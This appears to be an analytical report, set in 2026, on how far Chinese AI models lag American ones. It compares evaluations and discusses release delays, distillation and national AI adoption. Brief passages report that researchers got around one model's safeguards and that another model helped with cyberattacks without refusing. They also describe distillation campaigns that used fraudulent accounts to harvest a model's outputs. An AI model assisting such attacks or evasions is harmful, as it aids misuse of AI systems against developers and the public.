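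The eight-month lag is therefore credible for V4 Pro, but it is less reliable as a figure for China, which is how the title of the Hacker News thread presents it. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scores higher on Epoch AI's scale, at 151.0. The first American model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so China's lag on the day V4 Pro came out was 5.2 months.

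### Lags in different domains

CAISI's next major evaluation of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gave two different lags. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. The report rates its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks alone, the report rates it as similar to Opus 4.6, which was only a little over four months older.

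CAISI fitted a separate item response model to the cyber results, so GLM-5.2 has one ability score for cyber and another overall. Both scores can be right, because the one-parameter model represents each AI model's ability as a single number, an average over strengths and weaknesses that may differ widely.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, which would make its lag between three weeks and two months. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming at its release. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. A single test can mislead here too, because GPT-5.5 scored 78%, far above Opus 4.8, although Epoch AI puts the two models within a point of each other.

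CAISI used different tests to estimate China's lag at eight months with V4 Pro and six months with GLM-5.2, so the difference doesn't show that the lag shrank. The 15 benchmarks in the July report exclude ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and include a new cyber benchmark, ExploitBench. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, which scored 44%.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tested the cyber abilities of both models with its own tasks. One part of the evaluation had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually need ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before its release, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5,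 which was released five months before it.

The other part used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to complete a long sequence of steps without help. The institute published detailed results for one 32-step network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also stop halfway because it can't plan over a long period, rather than because it lacks a particular cyber skill.

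| Comparison | V4 Pro's lag | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | about 2 months | 3 weeks to 2 months (programming) |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | – | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from the first better American model | 8.5 months | 6.9 months |

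UK AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open-weight and closed models in general capability at four to eight months, based on outside data. The cyber figures may slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, since UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

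The measured lag also depends on how a test limits each model's resources. UK AISI allowed every model up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per run on the simulated network. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro. An evaluation that gave every model the same amount of money might well show a shorter lag.

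### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, led to the widest disagreement so far. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model, only a week earlier, so a reader who counted wins could conclude that China had caught up with OpenAI.

By scaling01's count, 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks test vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. None of the 35 tests cyber skills, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 considers none of them a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark that Moonshot left out, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

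Independent indexes are broader, but they also give different lags. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 ranked third in the world, between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released those models 49 and 37 days before K3, so the backward lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI, scaling01's preliminary estimate of the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Much of the difference comes from how the two indexes combine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand, and K3's strengths, agentic work and short programming tasks, make up 58% of the total. scaling01 thinks this weighting makes the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

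Epoch AI's index uses a form of item response theory that gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In Anthropic's version of the method, GPQA-Diamond has a difficulty of a little under 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability close to that level, so it should score about 50%, and it scored 50.4%. A benchmark on which all the leading models score about the same has little effect on their order, whatever its subject.

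K3's ECI is uncertain, but not enough to make the two indexes agree. Epoch AI's interval for K3 in September ran from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores held fixed, K3's lag on its release day would be 7.1 months at the lower end and 2.8 months at the upper end. Even 2.8 months is well above the 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. On that index, scaling01 estimates a trend lag of 2.9 months, which is closer, but the same method gives 6.1 months on the ECI.

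A joint British and American test then found K3 far below the leading American models in cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models reached ExploitBench's highest level on an average of 20 of its 41 tasks, while K3 reached it on none. On the simulated network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

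Those differences in scores are very large, but the lag in months may be ordinary. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found level in cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, a model 5.3 months older than K3. K3 also scored below the 41% that GPT-5.5, which is 2.8 months older, had achieved on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report. If the results of the two evaluations are comparable, K3's cyber lag was between about three and five months, much like its lag on the ECI. American cyber scores had risen so quickly since April that even a short lag meant a large difference in scores. The estimate is rough because K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than those of other models.

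Some observers suspect that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, describes a brittleness in K3 that suggests this. The ECI result is consistent with that suspicion, but we would also expect it if K3 were simply better at programming than at mathematics.

New tests offer some protection against tuning, at least for models released before them. On one of these, Surge AI's tax benchmark *DAYJOB*, K3 passed none of its attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1.2% and the best American model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8%. But nearly every model fails nearly every attempt, which is the opposite problem to saturation. American models with similar scores on general tests also get very different scores on this one. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both have an ECI of 166, according to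 Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 9.6%.

### Why percentage gaps are not months

News reports often give the gap between the United States and China as a percentage. Caixin Global's headline for the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index was *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a similar figure. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily reported that it was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

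The 2.7% is meaningless because its scale has an arbitrary zero point, and other scales have the same problem. V4 Pro scores 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale (800 against 1260) but only 6% below it on the ECI (149.2 against 158.7). The time lag differs much less between the two scales, since V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5 on both.

Percentages of tasks solved have a real zero, but the gap between two models can shrink just because both are nearing 100%, an effect called saturation. Suppose the leader scores 80% on a benchmark and the follower scores 72%, which is 10% lower. A year later they score 95% and 92%, and the follower is only 3% behind. In odds, however, the leader's advantage has grown slightly, from 1.56 times the follower's odds to 1.65 times. Saturation could explain some of the fall in a figure like Bloomberg Intelligence's, although a strong new Chinese model would lower it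 too.

Like any score gap, a percentage can't be converted into a lag without the dates of the leader's past scores. But estimates in months can be just as hard to interpret when no method is given. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed the gap to two to three months. The article names no test behind either figure. The estimate of two to three months is close to K3's trend lag on Artificial Analysis's index. But two to three years is far longer than any lag in Epoch AI's data, where the longest since 2023 is about 14 months.

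### The lag in late 2026

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 contains the most recent full set of ECI scores. K3 is the best Chinese model, at 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scores 155.2, almost six points more than the April version. The best American model, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5.

American models have since moved much further ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is almost 17 points above K3, or 14 months at the average speed of 14 points a year, but the American frontier rose much faster than that between June and November. However, Fable 5.2 doesn't change the backward lag.

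If K3 is still China's best model, the lag on 5 December 2026 is nine months, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. But the September data do not cover newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If one of them scores higher than K3, the lag is shorter.

| Best Chinese score on the ECI | First better American model | Lag on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
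| 157.3 (Kimi K3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 9.0 months |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 7.4 months |
| 162 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 5.9 months |

A score of 162 would require a gain of almost five points in less than five months. That is possible, since China's best score rose by 11 points in the seven and a half months before K3's release. But a smaller gain fits better with the latest measurement in another domain, cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. At least one major Chinese release, Z.ai's GLM-5.5, has also been delayed. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to new American restrictions on access to computing power and to tighter measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation,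 the training of one model on another's output.

The best estimate for early December 2026 therefore puts China seven or eight months behind in general capability, with anything from six to nine months plausible. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, so its headline figure does not independently confirm the upper end of that range. The lag is probably shorter for everyday programming and office tasks, since K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out.

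## What do release dates leave out?

The lags described so far are measured from the day a developer released a model. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using it for months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much release dates can leave out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It withheld the model from everyone else because Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

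The public got similar abilities on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

The first and last of these dates are 3.5 months apart, half of Epoch AI's seven-month average for China's lag. The table shows the lag from each date to 7 March 2027, when scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's estimated level.

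| Starting date | Who got access | Lag if China catches up on 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff | 12.4 months |
| 7 April 2026 | Selected partners | 11.0 months |
| 9 June 2026 | The public, through Fable 5 | 8.9 months |

scaling01 uses the April date, partly because the version that staff had in February may not be the one Anthropic later tested and described. The other reason is that the internal dates of most other models are unknown, and backdating only one model would make the comparison inconsistent.

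Anthropic also kept working during those 3.5 months. Fable 5 costs less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model trained from the earlier one.

The best starting date depends on the purpose. February is the right one for judging when Anthropic's engineers could first use the model to help build its successor, while June is better for judging when an ordinary company could.

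### If both countries hold models back

Chinese developers may also use their models internally before release. If an analyst dates both countries' models by first internal use, the lag changes only by the difference between the two delays:

lag by internal use = lag by release + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose Chinese models lag American ones by seven months when measured by release date, and American developers hold their models for 3.5 months before release. If Chinese developers hold theirs for one month, the lag measured by internal use is 9.5 months. If they also hold theirs for 3.5 months, the lag is still seven months.

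The delay before release has varied among American models. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says that GPT-4 finished pretraining about seven months before its release and that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, so part of those seven months went to further training.

Redwood Research thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation because they face more competition, but AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes leading models as spending months in internal use. These accounts can both be true if testing and refinement take up most of those months. Shortly before GPT-5.6 became generally available in July 2026, the head of the software company MagicPath AI wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds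 with launch imminent* (2026). He may have started with an earlier version.

Comparable figures for Chinese developers are hard to find. In scaling01's judgement, more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the gap. Release dates therefore probably understate the American lead a little, though the size of the error is a guess.

### What delays a release

Anthropic spent much of the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of staff working on them by moving people from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public still didn't get everything the model could do, because when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

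A general release date can therefore be wrong for a particular domain. The Decoder reported that UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when comparing them with Kimi K3 on cyber tasks. The American scores therefore reflect abilities that most customers could not use. K3 helped with the attacks without refusing.

The US government became another source of delay in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order directed federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Then, on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive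 to suspend access* (2026) called the directive a misunderstanding.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

OpenAI's delay was shorter, at 13 days. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it was limiting the model to trusted partners at the government's request. There were about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and CAISI evaluated the model during the preview. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

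Delays of two or three weeks are short compared with a seven-month lag, but they may become routine. Anthropic has promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it, so it is hard to predict how long future delays will be.

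Companies also have commercial reasons to delay a release. A developer that keeps a strong model to itself can use it for its own research without giving competitors the same tool. Limited computing capacity can also restrict access to a model. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately until it had more capacity.

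A model's release date can also differ by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes some models that reached Europe late and others that never did. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Chinese open-weight models often have two release dates, because the developer may offer a model as an online service before publishing its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The wait can be longer. In early April 2026, AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six Chinese models whose weights the developers had promised but not yet published. A hospital or ministry that wants to run a model on its own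 computers has to wait for the later date.

### How the choice of day changes the result

Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. One of these was probably Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

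A fall of six places sounds worse than it is because a ranking counts every model separately. An American company can push K3 down three places by releasing three strong models, but those releases don't change K3's backward lag, which grows only as time passes.

On 22 July, six days after K3's announcement, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". This matched Artificial Analysis's index, on which K3 was five to seven weeks behind at its release, but on the ECI it was more than four months behind. By 15 September, K3's lag on Artificial Analysis's index had grown to between 3.2 and 3.6 months. Journalists often write about the gap just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

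The suspension of Fable 5 had a similar effect in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was the strongest Claude model available to the public that week, but a stronger one was available on 10 June and again on 1 July. Epoch AI's frontier doesn't fall when a developer withdraws a model, so the suspension didn't change the lag on the ECI.

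scaling01 argues that K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back their best models. By this account, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training by July, and nobody would have talked about China catching up if they had been public. Fable 5.1 did come out only 47 days after K3's announcement, which fits the argument but doesn't show when its training ended.

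### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The dispute is about companies that do this with a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs.

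| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | programming, tool use |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | tool use, programming, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |

According to Anthropic, some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced text for training another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that a developer could reward its own model for answers Claude rated highly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

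Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't include the underlying records in its post, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs.

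The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic says that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no estimate. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic's post doesn't mention Alibaba or Z.ai, and by mid-2026 both had models about as capable as the best from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba and Z.ai may have distilled American models without being caught, but we would also expect their results if distillation were only a small part of Chinese progress.

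scaling01 looked for indirect evidence in the speed of progress. Since the period from August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less computing power. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate of distillation's effect. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, and developers can tune their models to the well-known tests in the index.

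Followers can also learn a lot without using a competitor's outputs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI thinks this kind of learning is probably too limited to close the gap between leaders and followers, but it could still shorten it.

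Chinese developers also learn from one another. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, some people credit DeepSeek for China's ability to keep up, because it publishes a strong base model that other companies improve with further training.

Fable 5 could have played only a limited role in K3's development. The public could use it from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, a total of less than three weeks before K3's announcement. That is almost certainly too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable 5's outputs. It may have been long enough to use them in the last stage of training, although when Fable 5 flagged a request as distillation, it passed the request to Opus 4.8. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for much longer.

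The Decoder sees K3's weak cyber results as support for the accusation of distillation, because Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests and would leave distillers few such outputs to train on. But K3 lagged about as far behind on cyber tasks as it did in general, so there is little extra weakness to explain. The results for GLM-5.2 are ambiguous too. It matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked such requests, so Z.ai could have learned those skills from Claude's outputs or developed them itself.

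### Copying and independent ability

A country can stay seven months behind by doing its own research or by copying the leader, and release dates show the same lag either way. If the leader cuts off access, a country that copies would fall further behind than one that does its own research.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on the ECI. The follower could gain only seven points a year on its own, but it keeps pace by copying each new model. If collecting the leader's outputs, training on them and releasing the result takes seven months, the follower stays seven months behind, or 8.2 points. In this case the lag measures how long copying takes.

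If the leader then blocks all copying, the follower slows to seven points a year. After a year, it has fallen 15.2 points, or 13 months, behind. A follower that had kept pace through its own research would still be seven months behind.

A criminal who uses a Chinese model to attack a company's network can do the same damage whether or not the developer copied the skill. So the measured lag is the right figure for judging what people can do with Chinese models today, but it is much less useful for judging whether China could take the lead.

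Copying also makes the date of public release more important, because developers can't distil a model they can't access. Few organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so most distillers couldn't start until Fable 5 was released in June. If copying takes seven months, a distilled model would appear seven months after Fable 5 but 10.5 months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February.

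Tighter restrictions on access to American models could show how much Chinese developers depend on them. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 doesn't settle the question, because the new limits on computing power may have caused the delay instead.

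## In which country do the most people use AI?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the highest share of people using AI, while China almost certainly has the most users. Microsoft estimates that 73.3% of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States. China had 602 million users in December 2025, according to its official statistics, which is more than the US population of about 340 million.

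### How Microsoft estimates AI user share

AI user share is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft can't observe everyone, so it starts with Windows computers and scales up. Misra and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Microsoft finds the share of Windows users who visit at least one of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. The data come from telemetry, the diagnostic records that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the user opts out.
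2. If unusually few people in a country share their data, Microsoft moves the country's figure towards the global average. A country with half the average rate of data sharing ends up midway between its own figure and the global one.
3. Microsoft adjusts for people without a computer. It divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate the number of all PCs and tablets, then divides by the working-age population. It converts the result to a factor between 0.1, for the country with the fewest devices per person, and 1, for roughly the top tenth of countries.
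4. To estimate use on phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic.
5. Microsoft adds the desktop and phone shares and subtracts an estimate of the people it has counted twice.

Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and the device factor is 0.5. Then 20% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, the share who use it on a phone is also 20%. Microsoft assumes that the two kinds of use are independent, so 20% of the 20%, or 4% of people, do both. The AI user share is therefore 20% + 20% − 4% = 36%.

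The last step probably makes the estimate too high. As Misra and colleagues acknowledge, people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on a phone. If half of the computer users in the example also used it on a phone, the share would be 30% instead of 36%. Step 4 also assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers the same way they divide the rest of their internet use, which is hard to check.

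Microsoft lists internet access among its adjustments, but the formula has no separate term for it. Misra and colleagues use internet access in a second measure, AI users as a share of people who are online. This share is much higher in countries where few people have internet access. Pakistan's rises from 10% to 33%, and Zambia's from 12% to 34%.

### The results up to mid-2026

The second-quarter 2026 figures come from two news reports on Microsoft's September edition: InfoQuest's Thai-language summary (2026) and IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The earlier figures come from Microsoft's own tables.

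| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | nearly 50% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
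| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The UAE was less than one point ahead of Singapore in the first half of 2025 and is now nine points ahead. South Korea has risen fastest among the large economies, from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft links part of that rise to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models and led to a surge in ChatGPT use. South Korea has developers of strong models, but an American model brought in many of the country's new users.

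The United States ranked 23rd, then 24th, and has been 21st in both quarters of 2026. These changes in rank mean little because many countries have nearly the same share. In the first quarter of 2026, only 0.3 points separated the United States from Poland in 24th place. But the United States is much further behind the top ten. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* concludes from the American figures that leadership in models and infrastructure doesn't by itself lead to widespread use.

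Wealth explains much of the ranking. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's income per person and its share of AI users, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. But AI use in the United States is lower than its income would predict.

### How far to trust the ranking

Occasional and heavy users count equally toward AI user share. Microsoft excludes people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, but those minutes include everything Microsoft records, not just time spent on AI, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains.

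Microsoft's figures also look low for the United States. A November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI, according to China Innovation Watch. Microsoft's estimate at the time was 28.3%. One likely reason is that Microsoft counts visits to only 19 services and misses AI features in other products. Survey respondents may also misremember their own use.

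If the survey is right, Microsoft's ranking exaggerates the UAE's advantage. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 put use in the UAE at 64.0%, which is 2.3 times the American level. But the survey puts American use at 54.6%, so even if every working-age person in the UAE used AI, the UAE's level would be only 1.8 times as high.

The UAE may still be first. Misra and colleagues report that their five leading countries also rank in the top 20 of several other AI indices, but that is weak evidence for which country comes first. An independent survey in the UAE, with the same questions as the American one, would be a much better test.

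The top two countries are also small and mostly urban. The UAE has about 11 million people and Singapore about six million, similar to large American metropolitan areas. The US average covers 340 million people, including those in San Francisco and in poor rural counties. If Microsoft listed American cities separately, some would almost certainly rank well above 21st.

Microsoft doesn't give separate estimates for countries with fewer than two million people, so its ranking omits Luxembourg and Iceland, rich countries that might well have pushed the United States further down. The limit is reasonable because a few heavy users can distort the figures for a very small country. A World Bank ranking based on visits to ChatGPT per internet user had Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, which Misra and colleagues attribute to this kind of distortion.

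For some larger countries, Microsoft has too little data and uses a regional average. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Mali, therefore have the same share, 10.1%. The averages give especially odd results in the measure that covers only internet users. Burundi's share on that measure is 55%, not far below Singapore's 61%, because it is an East African average of 6.4% divided by Burundi's own very low rate of internet access.

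### China's missing users

Microsoft's estimate for China is much too low. Microsoft has limited telemetry in parts of the country. Its list of AI services also includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba but not ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular one, so the estimate leaves out anyone who uses only Doubao. In May 2026 Doubao had 382 million monthly users, compared with 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to figures from the Chinese research firm QuestMobile reported in TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026).

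The trend in Microsoft's series is equally doubtful. China's share rose by 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest increase of any economy in the table. But QuestMobile found that the number of people using Chinese AI apps grew by 85% in the year to May 2026.

Even Microsoft's own researchers give a higher figure than the ranking. Misra and colleagues estimate that China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, giving China more than 195 million users and making it the world's largest AI market. The 20% is a three-month average, but the 15.4% in their table includes data from as far back as late 2024, when far fewer people in China used AI. The older data explains why the 15.4% is lower, but not why the later figures in the series, 16.3% and 16.4%, are still below 20%.

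China's official statistics count people who have used a generative AI product in the previous six months. China Innovation Watch reports that the number of users by that definition grew from about 249 million in December 2024 to 602 million, or 42.8% of the population, in December 2025. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility* cites a lower official figure for 2025, 36.5%, which is still more than double Microsoft's.

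QuestMobile's data make the official count plausible. QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of AI apps in May 2026, about 35% of the population. We would expect its figure to be lower than the official one because it covers use within one month instead of six and excludes AI features built into phones and other apps.

Usage data from American developers can't show how many people use AI in China. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not officially available in mainland China, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have data only on people there who get around the restrictions. Many of those people connect through servers abroad, which makes them look like users in another country. Data from a single developer are also a poor guide to total use elsewhere, since a country may rank low for Claude because its people prefer ChatGPT.

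### Share, number and intensity

Whether the United States or China is ahead depends on what is counted.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people, Microsoft, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | United States |
| Share of people, national counts, late 2025 | 54.6% of working-age people | 42.8% of the whole population | unclear |
| Number of users, Microsoft, early 2026 | about 70 million | about 160 million | China |
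| Number of users, national counts, late 2025 | about 120 million | 602 million | China |
| Time spent per user | no matching figure | 183 minutes a month in AI apps | unknown |

China Innovation Watch concludes from the two national counts that a smaller share of people use AI in China than in the United States. But the American figure covers only working-age people, while the Chinese one includes children and the elderly in the population. Older people tend to use AI less. In an early Pew Research Center survey cited by Misra and colleagues, only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

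China has about 975 million people of working age, judging by figures from Misra and colleagues. If all 602 million users were in that group, they would be 62% of it. Some users are certainly younger or older, so the true share is lower, but it is probably higher than 42.8%. The American share, 54.6%, falls within that range, so the national counts don't show which country has the higher share of users.

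The ranking by number of users is much clearer. China has more than twice as many as the United States even by Microsoft's low estimate, and five times as many by the national counts.

India is a more serious competitor for first place. It has roughly as many working-age people as China, and Microsoft estimated that 17.6% of them used AI in early 2026. On Microsoft's figures, India would have slightly more users than China, but that result depends on the faulty estimate for China. To match China's official count, more than 60% of India's working-age people would have to use AI, about three and a half times Microsoft's estimate.

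Intensity is the hardest of the three to compare. QuestMobile found that users of Chinese AI apps opened them an average of 92.7 times and spent 183 minutes in them each month. That is about three two-minute visits a day, which suggests quick questions more than long working sessions. A programmer who uses AI all day may spend more time on it in one morning than the average Chinese app user does in a month. A ranking would need the same data for American users, including those who work mainly on computers.

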